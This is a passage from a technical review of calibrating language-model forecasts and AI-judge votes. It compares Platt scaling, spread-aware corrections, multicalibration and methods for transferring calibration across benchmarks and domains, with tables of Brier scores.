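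| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.151 | 0.139 | 0.138 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.143 | 0.142 | 0.135 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.169 | 0.151 | 0.138 | 0.137 |

The calibrator had the best score for all four models, but for Claude Sonnet 4, Platt scaling on the probabilities instead of their log-odds achieved about four fifths of the calibrator's improvement with two parameters. Human forecasts improved the calibrator's score by 0.001 to 0.003, which is no more than the typical variation between training runs. A constant forecast of 17%, the base rate of the test events, would have scored 0.141, better than any of the raw forecasts.

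These results do not show whether ensemble spread is useful. The calibrator receives one forecast and no information about how much repeated samples disagree. It also receives the question, so it can learn that some kinds of event rarely happen, which Platt scaling cannot do. Dai and colleagues also did not apply Platt scaling to the averaged forecasts, which would have been the natural benchmark for a correction that uses the whole ensemble.

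The variance of repeated samples was more informative about the Brier score than the model's stated confidence, though it distinguished less well among the most uncertain questions. The calibrator's variance followed the error more consistently.

However, a signal can predict the Brier score without helping to correct the forecast. A perfectly calibrated forecast of 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.05 for a forecast of 5%. Sample variance also tends to be larger near 50%. A standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds corresponds to about 12 percentage points around a forecast of 50%, but only about 2 points around 5%. High variance and high Brier scores would therefore occur together even if every forecast were calibrated, so an analyst has to test a spread term among questions with the same average forecast.

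### Votes from judges

Many AI judges vote for one of two answers. In that case a separate spread term adds no information, because the share of votes for the first answer, v, determines the variance of the votes, v(1 − v). A 5–4 vote should produce a less confident forecast than a 9–0 vote, but Platt scaling applied to the vote share can achieve this without a spread term.

Ties provide some extra information. Dadkhahi and colleagues asked one judge to compare the same two answers several times, each time voting for the first answer, for the second or for a tie. From the counts they calculated two quantities:

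s = ½ ln((votes for first + 1)/(votes for second + 1)), t = ln((ties + 1)/(all votes + 1)).

The probabilities that the first answer is better, that the second is better and that they are equally good are then proportional to

e^(βs), e^(−βs) and e^(η + γt).

The three parameters β, η and γ come from labelled comparisons. With invented values of β = 1, η = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, a 9–0 vote for the first answer gives it a 79% chance of being better, with 13% for a tie and 8% for the second answer. A 5–4 vote gives 43%, 21% and 36% for the same three outcomes.

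Dadkhahi and colleagues fitted the parameters by minimising the discrete ranked probability score, which is the CRPS for a few ordered categories. Between 50 and 100 labelled comparisons were usually enough. They tested the method on two translation tasks and six tasks from RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferences between AI responses. They counted an error of 1 for confusing a tie with a preference and 2 for choosing the wrong answer. With 12 votes per comparison, the fitted method's average error on factual questions was 0.45, compared with 0.65 for a majority vote. The fitted method was also better on the other seven tasks.

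Some of this improvement came from correcting how often the judge declared a tie. On the factual questions, 53% of the pairs were truly tied, but the majority vote produced a tie in only about 6%. On the Chinese-to-English translations, it produced too many ties, 49% compared with a true share of 18%. The comparison therefore shows that a small labelled set is valuable, but not how much the vote margin contributed.

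They also applied parameters fitted on one task to the others. Most transfers within RewardBench 2 worked about as well as fitting to the task itself. Parameters from the factual questions were an exception, even though that task had a similar share of true ties. Transfers between RewardBench 2 and translation were usually poor.

When the judges are different models, how to interpret their disagreement depends on which models disagree. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) points out that a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, provided that the analyst knows this and reverses its votes. Suppose one judge of each kind compares two answers that are equally likely to be better, and their errors are independent. If both vote for the first answer, its chance of being better remains 50%. If the better judge votes for the first and the worse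 judge for the second, that chance rises to 84%. An analyst who relied on a single measure of spread, which ignores the judges' identities, would be less confident when the judges disagreed, although in this example they should be more confident.

Li also proved that adding a judge never worsens the best achievable Brier score, but the proof assumes that the analyst knows how reliable each judge is. The analyst has to estimate that reliability from labelled data in the domain or, if there are none, from other datasets.

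Li's measurements on four benchmarks favour keeping weak judges, but the reported scores look too good. On JudgeBench, a majority vote chose the right answer in 70% of pairs. After a three-parameter correction, its logarithmic score was about 0.02, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of around 98%. A correction this simple could hardly produce such a score from the vote share. A likely explanation is that the benchmark data nearly always listed the right answer in the same position, and the correction learned that position.

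### When to include a spread term

EMOS has worked on ensembles from AI weather models, as in Kocsis and Baran's wind forecasts. No published study appears to have fitted EMOS to an ensemble of language-model forecasts or judges' scores. The closest methods are Murphy's shrinkage rule and Dadkhahi and colleagues' model of votes, but neither isolates the benefit of using spread.

EMOS is most promising where several judges give numerical grades and experts have graded some of the same work. An analyst can then use the expert grades to measure the size of each error and check whether errors are larger when the judges disagree. For yes-or-no questions, a spread term is more likely to help when the ensemble members find different evidence, as separate search agents may, than when they merely reword the same reasoning.

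In either case the gain is likely to be small. At the Vienna wind station, where the spread had a clear physical meaning, using it properly improved the forecasts by only around 1%. An analyst should therefore fit Platt scaling first, then add the spread term and compare the two on questions that neither fit has used. Keeping c at or above zero, as EMOS does with its own spread coefficient, prevents the fit from making forecasts more confident when the members disagree, and lets the correction reduce to Platt scaling if the spread is useless.

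Forecasts in the labelled and unlabelled domains must also be made with the same model, prompt, tools and number of samples, or a given spread will not mean the same thing in both. If that is impossible, or if there are only a few dozen labelled questions, Platt scaling alone is safer.

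## Do pooled parameters hold on a new set of questions?

At German weather stations, pooled EMOS parameters worked about as well outside the training set as inside it. The equivalent for AI forecasts is a Platt slope and intercept fitted on one set of questions and applied to another. Few researchers have tried this on forecasts of real events. Their results offer some support for sharing the slope across question sets, but very little for sharing the intercept.

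### Fitting on one benchmark and correcting another

The AIA Forecaster report contains the most direct test. Alur and colleagues used three methods to correct the system's forecasts for 498 ForecastBench questions, and fitted each in two ways. For the in-benchmark fit, they left out one question at a time and used the others. For the transferred fit, they used a different set of questions that Halawi and colleagues released in 2024.

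Besides Platt scaling, they tried linear regression, which fits a straight line to the forecasts and outcomes, and isotonic regression. Isotonic regression replaces each forecast with the observed frequency among forecasts of similar size, constrained only so that a higher forecast never gets a lower corrected value. The last column below shows the gain from the transferred fit divided by the gain from the in-benchmark fit.

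| Correction | Brier score, in-benchmark fit | Brier score, transferred fit | Share of the gain that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 | 0.1140 | – |
| Platt scaling | 0.1071 | 0.1104 | 52% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1097 | 0.1134 | 14% |
| Linear regression | 0.1119 | 0.1125 | 71% |

All three transferred corrections met the modest standard of improving on the raw forecasts. Platt scaling kept about half of its gain and isotonic regression about a seventh. Linear regression kept the largest share, but mainly because its gain was small to begin with. Transferred Platt scaling still beat linear regression fitted on the benchmark itself.

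These differences are small, and Alur and colleagues give no intervals for them. By a rough calculation, the loss of 0.0033 from transferring Platt scaling has a standard error of nearly 0.002 if the in-benchmark Platt forecasts are calibrated and the 498 outcomes are independent. The data are therefore compatible with almost all of the gain surviving, or almost none. However, the outcomes are not independent. All but 76 of the questions come from datasets such as share prices rather than from prediction markets, and ForecastBench often repeats the same dataset question for several dates. A share price that is above its starting value after 30 days is likely to be above it after 90 days too.

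The starting score is also slightly unclear. The complete AIA Forecaster includes a supervisor agent, which searches for evidence to settle disagreements between the ten runs and lowers the uncorrected score from 0.1140 to 0.1125. The Platt results may include the supervisor, because one of them has the same final score as the complete system. If they do, the starting score is 0.1125, and the share of the improvement that survived falls from 52% to 39%.

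Both sets consist of yes-or-no questions about public events, so the new questions were similar to those used to fit the correction. It might do much worse if an analyst fitted it on election questions and applied it to mathematical proofs. The sets do differ somewhat, because Halawi and colleagues took their questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, while most of these ForecastBench questions come from datasets.

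### Why isotonic regression lost more

Platt scaling uses the same slope for forecasts of 20%, 60% and 95%, so an oddity in one part of the range has little effect on it. Isotonic regression can fit each part separately. Suppose a benchmark contains 20 forecasts between 60% and 65%, and most of them are forecasts that a swimming record will stand, which nearly always happens. If 18 of the 20 events happen, isotonic regression moves all forecasts in that range to about 90%. On a new set of questions, forecasts in the same range may concern elections, and 90% could be far too high.

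Leaving out one question at a time shows when a method has fitted chance patterns, and isotonic regression scored worse than Platt scaling even within the benchmark. But this check cannot detect a dependence on patterns that run through the whole benchmark. If the same question appears with several dates, the training data may contain near-copies of the question left out. Some of isotonic regression's gain within the benchmark may therefore not have been real, which would make its loss in transfer look larger than it was.

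A flexible correction method does little harm when there are plenty of outcomes and the source stays the same. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) corrected probabilities from sources other than LLMs on 4,974 questions, always fitting the corrections to earlier questions. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling were almost tied, with Brier scores of 0.0756 and 0.0757. The weather results were similar, in that the local parameters that worked best at their own stations transferred worst.

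### A slope chosen in advance

To avoid overfitting to the benchmarks, Alur and colleagues set the AIA Forecaster's slope to √3, the value from Neyman and Roughgarden's theorem, instead of fitting a correction. This gave a Brier score of 0.1076, which achieved 93% of the gain from the in-benchmark fit and was better than the score from the slope fitted on the other question set. Applying √3 to the mean log-odds of the ten runs gave 0.1085.

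The theorem supports this use only loosely, so the good result may be partly luck. It also helps that the Brier score changes slowly near the best slope. In hindsight, the best slope on this benchmark was 2.27, which turns a forecast of 75% into 92% instead of 87%, but using it would have improved the score only modestly more.

Alur and colleagues attribute the hedging to the way developers train LLMs on human feedback. However, the median forecasts of superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) also needed to be moved closer to 0 or 1 on these questions, with a best slope of 1.72. One possible reason is that pooling forecasts from people with different information makes the result too cautious, which would apply to other question sets too. Another is that the benchmark contains many nearly certain events, in which case the slope might not suit a different mix of questions.

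A fixed slope above 1 is meant for forecasts that are too cautious. It would have worsened the forecasts of the seven LLMs that Dai and colleagues found to be overconfident. It also moves any forecast on the wrong side of 50% further from the truth.

### Separate offsets for question sources

Murphy's hierarchical Platt scaling combines pooled and local parameters in one formula:

corrected log-odds = A + B × L + δₛ.

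The slope B and intercept A are the same for all questions, and δₛ is the offset for source s, one of nine sources on ForecastBench. The fit minimises the logarithmic score plus a penalty equal to the sum of the squared offsets. The penalty keeps each offset near zero unless the source has enough outcomes to justify a larger one. A new source has no outcomes, so its offset is zero and its forecasts are adjusted using only A and B.

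For his main model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no overall gain from calibration that he could distinguish from chance. He found small gains in preliminary runs with a weaker model, Kimi K2.5. He measured them in points of the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. For a forecaster with a Brier score near 0.09, a one-point gain lowers the Brier score by about 0.006.

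| Kimi K2.5 | Gain from ordinary Platt scaling | Gain with source offsets |
|---|---|---|
| With the crowd's forecast | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Without the crowd's forecast | 1.48 | 1.80 |

Ordinary Platt scaling, which uses one slope and one intercept for everything, achieved 73% of the larger gain in the first row and 82% in the second. This is mildly encouraging for transfer, because a new source would receive only the shared part. But the gains have no uncertainty intervals, and they don't show whether the shared part would have worked on a source outside the fit.

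Murphy's cross-validation cannot settle that either. He left out one outcome on one date at a time. His 400 question-date instances produced 791 outcomes, because dataset questions resolved on about three dates each, so a question's other dates could stay in the training data when one was left out. Murphy warns that the results may therefore be too optimistic and do not establish how well the correction works on unseen questions. A fairer test would fit the correction on eight sources and score it on the ninth with an offset of zero.

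The offsets also cannot correct every difference between sources. Murphy notes that the model tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from the economic database DBnomics. Correcting both requires two slopes, but the formula has only one. This contrast may not reflect the subject matter, because in his main ForecastBench configuration a simple statistical model produces the DBnomics forecasts without the LLM. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* allows both the slope and the intercept to vary between groups of questions and pulls them towards the pooled values when a group has few outcomes.

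### What labels are worth in three areas of biology

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measured how much a local correction can achieve. They gave LLMs up to 16 experimental results and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. The hypotheses covered three domains: drug effects on genes in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits. Each domain had 2,000 test cases, half of them true.

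The raw forecasts of two leading models were worse on average than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. Igoe and colleagues then fitted Platt scaling separately in each domain, using each half of the cases to correct the other.

| Domain | GPT-5.6 Sol, raw | GPT-5.6 Sol, local Platt | Claude Opus 5, raw | Claude Opus 5, local Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.339 | 0.219 | 0.338 | 0.223 |
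| Gene dependency | 0.268 | 0.180 | 0.292 | 0.179 |
| Genetic variants | 0.257 | 0.217 | 0.202 | 0.197 |
| Average | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.277 | 0.200 |

The average gains of about 0.08 are more than ten times the best gain on ForecastBench. They also vary widely. Labels reduced Claude Opus 5's Brier score by 0.114 for drug effects but by less than 0.005 for genetic variants.

Igoe and colleagues publish the scores but not the fitted slopes and intercepts. The same parameters still cannot suit all three domains. Claude Opus 5's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 33 percentage points for drug effects but only 8 for genetic variants. The models mostly gave probabilities that were too low. As a rough illustration, suppose that the observed frequency is 50% in both domains and that every forecast is too low by its domain's average gap. The average forecast is then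 17% for drug effects and 42% for genetic variants. An intercept that raises 17% to 50% would raise 42% to 78%, which is 28 points too high instead of 8 points too low.

Much of this bias may come from the benchmark's design. A drug probably has no large effect on most genes, so a low starting probability is sensible outside a test in which half the hypotheses are true. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

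Igoe and colleagues also ran a leave-one-domain-out test, though on a trained model instead of Platt scaling. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, on two domains and tested it on the third. The model achieved 58% to 86% of the calibration improvement it got from training on all three domains, but almost none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. Its Brier scores were 0.254 for drug effects, 0.234 for gene dependency and 0.299 for genetic variants, so in two of the three domains it still did worse than a constant 50% forecast, which scores 0.25.

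Igoe and colleagues point out that calibration may have carried over because the hypotheses were equally balanced between true and false. A model that learns to centre its forecasts on 50% in two domains will also have the right centre in the third. Most real domains are not guaranteed to have this balance. In *Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates whether an LLM's answer is correct, calibration error averaged 0.271 in domains left out of training, compared with 0.050 after Platt scaling with about 100 labels from the left-out domain.

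### Is the slope shared?

The best evidence on how slopes vary comes from prediction markets. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted Platt scaling to contract prices on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket. These prices are forecasts by human traders, but they matter for AI systems that receive market prices as an input, as Murphy's does. A slope above 1 means prices were too close to 50%. The table shows some of the Kalshi slopes, grouped by how long was left until the contract closed.

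| Domain | Under 1 hour | 1 to 2 days | 1 week to 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 |

With a week to a month left, all six slopes are above 1, so a pooled slope would at least move prices in the right direction. When each domain is left out in turn, the average slope of the other five is closer to that domain's own slope than 1 (no correction) is in four of the six cases. For crypto and entertainment, the average is too high and does worse than no correction. In the last hour, averaging helps only finance, and only slightly, because some domains need prices moved away from 50% and others need them moved towards it.

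The true slopes probably vary less than the estimates in the table. Le estimates, on cautious assumptions, that about half of the variation between slopes is estimation noise. But political markets are underconfident on both exchanges, which is unlikely to be chance. At a price of 75%, political events on Kalshi happened about 89% of the time and weather events about 69%.

There is less data for LLMs, and most studies report the size of the miscalibration but not its direction. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 were well calibrated on politics and geopolitics, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 had larger calibration errors on entertainment and technology. A large calibration error could require a slope above or below 1, so these results do not show whether one slope would work for all topics.

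*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on Kalshi questions. On 19 questions about whether someone would mention a word or topic, the model was right 53% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.357. A forecaster who is right about half the time can score that badly only by being much too confident. On 83 sports questions, the model was right 76% of the time and scored 0.193. Its overconfidence was therefore probably worse on the mention questions than on the sports questions, but 19 questions are too few to estimate a slope.

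The prompt can affect calibration as much as the topic does. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were usually overconfident when asked directly for a probability. With a narrative prompt, which has the model tell a story about the outcome, two Claude Sonnet models became underconfident and gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. Correcting the overconfidence requires a slope below 1, while correcting the underconfidence requires one well above 1, so a slope fitted with one prompt would make forecasts from the other worse.

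The kind of task can also change the slope. When Igoe and colleagues showed models one experimental result at a time, every model tended to change its forecast by more than the evidence justified. This suggests a slope below 1, whereas the AIA Forecaster needed one above 1. Random variation between answers, however, makes the overreaction look larger than it is.

No published study appears to have fitted a slope to LLM forecasts of real events in all domains but one and scored it on the one left out. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) uses that design for AI judges. Until someone does the same for event forecasts, it makes sense to apply only part of the correction a pooled slope implies. Under the Brier score, moving a forecast halfway to the right value removes three quarters of the avoidable error. If the forecast was already right, half the correction adds only a quarter of the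 error that the full correction would add.

### Is the intercept shared?

An intercept is harder to transfer because it depends on how often events happen as well as on how the model behaves. Event rates can vary widely even within one source, and a single intercept for that source would have to serve all of them. In Murphy's base rates for ForecastBench questions based on Wikipedia, the historical rate of "yes" was 0% for new vaccines, 1% for a rise of at least 1% in a chess player's rating, 68% for chess rankings and 99% for swimming records.

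Question sets with different base rates can sometimes share an intercept. If a model already gives 98% to swimming records and 1% to new vaccines, its forecasts reflect the base rates. If its forecasts are too close to 50% in both cases, a slope above 1 corrects both without an intercept. The sets may need different intercepts when the forecasts are biased towards yes or no, or are too close to a base rate far from 50%.

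Models differ in whether they favour "yes" or "no". *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) measured this bias on yes-or-no questions about future science, using an index that is negative for models that favour "no". GPT-OSS and GPT-4o both scored −0.6, GPT-5.4 scored +0.2, and another model scored +0.8. An intercept fitted for one model could therefore increase another model's bias.

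Simple corrections also did badly in a second transfer test on real events. Dai and colleagues fitted corrections to questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and applied them to 3,208 questions from Kalshi. They report that the traditional methods, which include Platt scaling, generalised poorly and had even higher calibration errors on the Kalshi questions.

A difference in base rates is one plausible cause. Events happened 17% of the time in Dai and colleagues' Metaculus and Polymarket test set, while Le found that 38% of resolved Kalshi contracts ended in "yes". A correction fitted where most answers are "no" may lower forecasts too far where "yes" is more common. Dai and colleagues' own calibrator, which takes both the question and the forecast as input, did improve the Kalshi forecasts. It can use the question's wording to estimate how common an event is, much as the Swiss weather system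 uses altitude and slope to adapt its correction to a new site.

The AIA Forecaster experiment offers little evidence on intercepts, because Alur and colleagues mainly use a form of Platt scaling that has only a slope. That form is also safer to transfer when the new domain's base rate is unknown, because it doesn't carry over a general lean towards yes or no from another domain, though it doesn't correct an existing one either.

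## Can similar domains be recognised without labels?

If no single correction suits every domain, an analyst could use one fitted to the labelled domains that most resemble the new one. Semi-local fitting of this kind had mixed results at weather stations without observations. For AI tasks, the analyst must first find features on which to compare domains.

### What could replace climate and altitude

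Subject and question format are the obvious features for matching domains. A correction for one set of medical questions might suit another, and a correction for multiple-choice answers might suit other multiple-choice tests. The reasoning a model writes before it answers could also be compared, because it may show doubt, guessing or self-correction. Like a weather station's altitude, these features are available for every domain, with or without outcomes. Another candidate is the distribution of the model's confidence, which is the closest counterpart to a station's forecast history.

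That history is less useful without shared dates, because a question in a law exam has no counterpart in a chemistry exam. Translated test sets are a rare exception. Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026), in *Does System One Transfer?*, used sentences that native speakers had translated from Indonesian into regional languages. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a label and a probability, on the same sentences in each language.

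In all three datasets, Jev was right more often on sentences whose wording was closer to the Indonesian version. But its average calibration error was no higher on the regional languages than on Indonesian. Closeness to Indonesian therefore predicted the model's accuracy but not its calibration error. A similarity measure is useful for transferring calibration only if the domains it rates as similar need similar corrections.

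### Grouping answers by topic or by reasoning

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, compared topic with reasoning. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, answered the questions in four benchmarks. In a separate call, it read each question with its own answer and judged whether the answer was correct. The raw confidence was the probability it gave to "True" relative to "False".

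Fedorova and colleagues corrected this confidence by multicalibration, which aims for calibration within each of many overlapping groups. It works as follows.

1. Divide the labelled answers by group and by level of confidence, for example "chemistry questions with a confidence near 80%".
2. In each of these cells, compare the average confidence with the share of right answers.
3. Find the cell where a correction would lower the Brier score most, which depends on the size of the cell and the square of the gap. Replace the confidence there with the observed share of right answers.
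4. Repeat until the remaining gaps are small.

With one group that contains every answer, this is plain binning, which replaces each level of confidence with the accuracy observed at that level.

For the topic groups, they converted each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm found between 27 and 42 groups per benchmark. For the reasoning groups, another model, Gemma4-31B, read each piece of reasoning without the original question or the correct answer. It then answered ten yes-or-no questions about whether the reasoning

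- expressed uncertainty,
- expressed certainty,
- admitted a guess or a gap in knowledge,
- treated several answers as plausible,
- ruled out an answer for a stated reason,
- revised an earlier claim,
- checked a step independently,
- found fault with the question,
- ended in a firm answer despite unresolved doubts, or
- left a contradiction unresolved.

Grouping questions by topic can hide overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others, because the two errors cancel in the average. For example, among computer-security questions with a topic-corrected confidence of 70% to 80%, the average confidence was 76% and the accuracy was 75%. But only 50% of answers were right where the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, compared with 91% of the other 53 answers.

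The next table gives Brier scores when the correction is fitted and tested on separate parts of the same benchmark. MMLU and MMLU-Pro questions are multiple-choice, while TriviaQA and PopQA questions have short factual answers.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Raw | Plain binning | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83% | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
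| MMLU-Pro | 75% | 0.359 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 62% | 0.294 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 21% | 0.382 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

The raw confidence did worse than a constant forecast of 50% on three of the four benchmarks, so almost any sensible correction would improve on it.

Reasoning groups did better than topic groups on every dataset except PopQA. Part of the advantage probably comes from new information, since signs of doubt help separate right answers from wrong ones as well as correct the average confidence. The advantage also depends on which model reads the reasoning. When the much smaller Qwen3-4B answered the ten questions, reasoning groups scored 0.127 on MMLU, the same as topic groups.

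### The twelve transfers

Fedorova and colleagues then fitted each correction on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to the other three. The last column of the table gives the share of the gap that the reasoning groups closed, where the local fit is reasoning groups fitted on the target benchmark.

| Tested on | Fitted on | Raw | Plain binning | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both | Gap closed by reasoning groups |
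|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | MMLU-Pro | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.119 | 96% |
| | TriviaQA | 0.233 | 0.195 | 0.185 | 0.128 | 0.130 | 87% |
| | PopQA | 0.233 | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 | −6% |
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU | 0.359 | 0.187 | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 97% |
| | TriviaQA | 0.359 | 0.255 | 0.246 | 0.164 | 0.168 | 90% |
| | PopQA | 0.359 | 0.461 | 0.459 | 0.323 | 0.337 | 17% |
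| TriviaQA | MMLU | 0.294 | 0.259 | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.190 | 85% |
| | MMLU-Pro | 0.294 | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.174 | 0.176 | 93% |
| | PopQA | 0.294 | 0.319 | 0.271 | 0.208 | 0.212 | 66% |
| PopQA | MMLU | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 | 53% |
| | MMLU-Pro | 0.382 | 0.437 | 0.366 | 0.203 | 0.204 | 70% |
| | TriviaQA | 0.382 | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.169 | 87% |

Transferring from MMLU-Pro to MMLU is easy because the two benchmarks have similar questions in the same format. The transferred reasoning groups scored 0.118, almost as good as the 0.113 from a fit on MMLU itself.

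Transfer from MMLU to PopQA is much harder. Plain binning and topic groups both scored worse than the raw confidence (0.464 and 0.468 against 0.382). Reasoning groups lowered the score to 0.245, but that is barely better than forecasting 50% every time and about twice the 0.125 for reasoning groups fitted on PopQA. When transferred from PopQA to MMLU, even the reasoning groups scored slightly worse than the raw confidence (0.240 against 0.233).

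Reasoning groups had the best average score over the twelve transfers, at 0.191, compared with 0.290 for topic groups, 0.304 for plain binning and 0.317 for the raw confidence. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that topics found in one benchmark may poorly represent the questions in another, whereas "expressed uncertainty" has the same definition everywhere. Adding topic groups to the reasoning groups made the score worse in eleven of the twelve transfers.

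Question format did not reliably predict which benchmark would supply the best correction. TriviaQA and PopQA both ask for short factual answers, yet the best correction for TriviaQA came from the multiple-choice MMLU-Pro (0.174) and the worst from PopQA (0.208). For every target, the best source was the benchmark on which the model's accuracy was closest to its accuracy on the target, which suggests that differences in base rate matter more than format. An analyst without labels can't choose a source this way, because calculating accuracy on the target requires them.

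Reasoning groups partly avoid the need to match whole domains because they match individual answers. A hesitant answer on PopQA gets the correction learned from hesitant answers on MMLU. But the useful properties vary with the task. When Fedorova and colleagues had Qwen3-8B judge whether responses were unsafe, the same ten reasoning questions gave a Brier score of 0.118, worse than the 0.107 for topic groups. Adding five questions about safety reasoning improved the score to 0.108.

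Each correction in the transfer experiment was fitted to a single benchmark. The experiment did not test pooling, which would mean fitting a correction to three benchmarks together and testing it on the fourth. A pooled fit would have covered more varied accuracy and might have avoided the worst failures.

### Weighting domains by the similarity of their texts

An analyst can also borrow from many labelled domains and give more weight to those with similar texts. BetaConform does this for panels of up to 11 AI judges (Qu, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*). It estimates how often the panel's majority is wrong, but does not correct the probabilities for individual cases. It also needs a few labels from the new domain, ten in the main transfer test.

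The method starts from the number of judges who are right about each example. If the judges made independent errors, that number would follow a binomial distribution with one peak. Qu and colleagues found two peaks, near "all wrong" and "all right", so they fitted a mixture of two distributions, one for easy examples and one for hard ones. The mixture has five parameters. BetaConform estimates them separately for the new dataset and for each labelled one, then takes a weighted average. The weight of a dataset is

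log(number of labelled examples) × σ(α(similarity − β)),

where similarity compares the average meaning of the texts in the two datasets, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns log-odds into probabilities. The settings α and β determine how quickly the weight falls as the texts become less alike.

As an invented example, suppose α is 20 and β is 0.7. A dataset with 1,000 labels gets a weight of 6.1 if its similarity to the new domain is 0.8, and 0.12 if its similarity is 0.5. The new domain's own ten labels, with a similarity of 1, get 2.3. The dataset with a similarity of 0.8 therefore gets more than twice the weight of the new domain's own labels, which does harm if the judges behave differently on the two domains despite the similar texts.

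Qu and colleagues tested the transfer on 11 datasets, always borrowing from other datasets in the same broad category, such as hallucination detection. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and actual error rates, in percentage points.

| Judge model | Ten labels only | Ten labels and borrowed parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.8 | 11.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 12.9 | 11.2 |
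| InternLM-2.5-20B | 11.4 | 10.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.0 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

Borrowing helped in 38 of the 55 combinations of model and dataset. On TruthfulQA, it reduced Llama's error from 15.3 to 3.4 points. On LLMBar, a test of whether judges recognise which response follows the instructions, it reduced Llama's error from 17.0 to 8.0 points but raised GPT-3.5's from 17.0 to 21.9. Both models judged the same texts, so the similarity to the other datasets was also the same. Similarity between texts therefore cannot show whether a particular judge will behave similarly on them.

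The improved estimates are still unimpressive. If a majority is wrong 20% to 30% of the time, counting its mistakes on ten labelled examples gives an average error of about 10 or 11 points. Counting might therefore have achieved most of the gain over the five-parameter fit without borrowing anything.

### Distance from familiar cases

A correction can also depend on how unfamiliar a case is. CaliPPer (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that predict whether an immune receptor binds to a given target. It measures how far each new pair of molecules lies from the model's training data, and uses labelled data to learn how the reliability of "binds" and "does not bind" predictions changes with that distance. It moves predictions towards the base rate where they are no longer informative. If distance makes no difference, the method reduces to ordinary Platt scaling.

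On separate test data, CaliPPer improved the ranking of binders above non-binders in 22 of 30 comparisons. The choice of distance measure mattered a lot. For one type of receptor, a measure that combined three parts of the molecules had an average correlation of 0.87 with the models' performance, compared with 0.43 for a measure based on one part.

Developers of language models rarely publish their training data, so an outside analyst can't measure how far a new question is from it. The analyst could instead measure the question's distance from the labelled questions, which would at least give a reason to apply less of the correction to questions unlike any of those.

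### Predicting the slope from unlabelled questions

All these methods choose the measure of similarity in advance. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, instead trained a small neural network to work out which features matter. It reads the language model's internal representation of a question and predicts a temperature, the number that divides the log-odds in temperature scaling. The temperature for a task is the average prediction over its questions:

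τ = (1/N) × (sum of the network's outputs for the N questions).

The analyst trains the network on many labelled tasks. For each task, the network predicts a temperature, and the analyst applies it to the model's answers, then adjusts the network to improve the logarithmic score on the known answers. To predict a temperature for a new task, the network needs only the questions. The Swiss weather system uses altitude and slope in much the same way.

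Shen and colleagues ran a leave-one-domain-out test, holding out each task in turn. They also tried a pooled temperature, fitted to the same training tasks, and a local temperature, fitted to labels from the held-out task. They used LLaMA-2-Chat 7B and FLAN-T5-XL, which are now old models, but calibration transfer needs this test design. Their Brier scores cover all the answer options, so they aren't comparable with those of Fedorova and colleagues.

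| Model and tasks | Measure | Raw | Pooled | Thermometer | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, 57 MMLU subjects | Calibration error | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| | Brier score | 0.191 | 0.166 | 0.162 | 0.161 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, 57 MMLU subjects | Calibration error | 0.181 | 0.093 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| | Brier score | 0.167 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, 23 BIG-bench tasks | Calibration error | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.043 |
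| | Brier score | 0.183 | 0.168 | 0.160 | 0.157 |

On the MMLU subjects, the pooled temperature on its own closed about 85% of the gap in Brier score between the raw forecasts and a local fit, for both models. This is good evidence that a slope can transfer between exam subjects that share a format.

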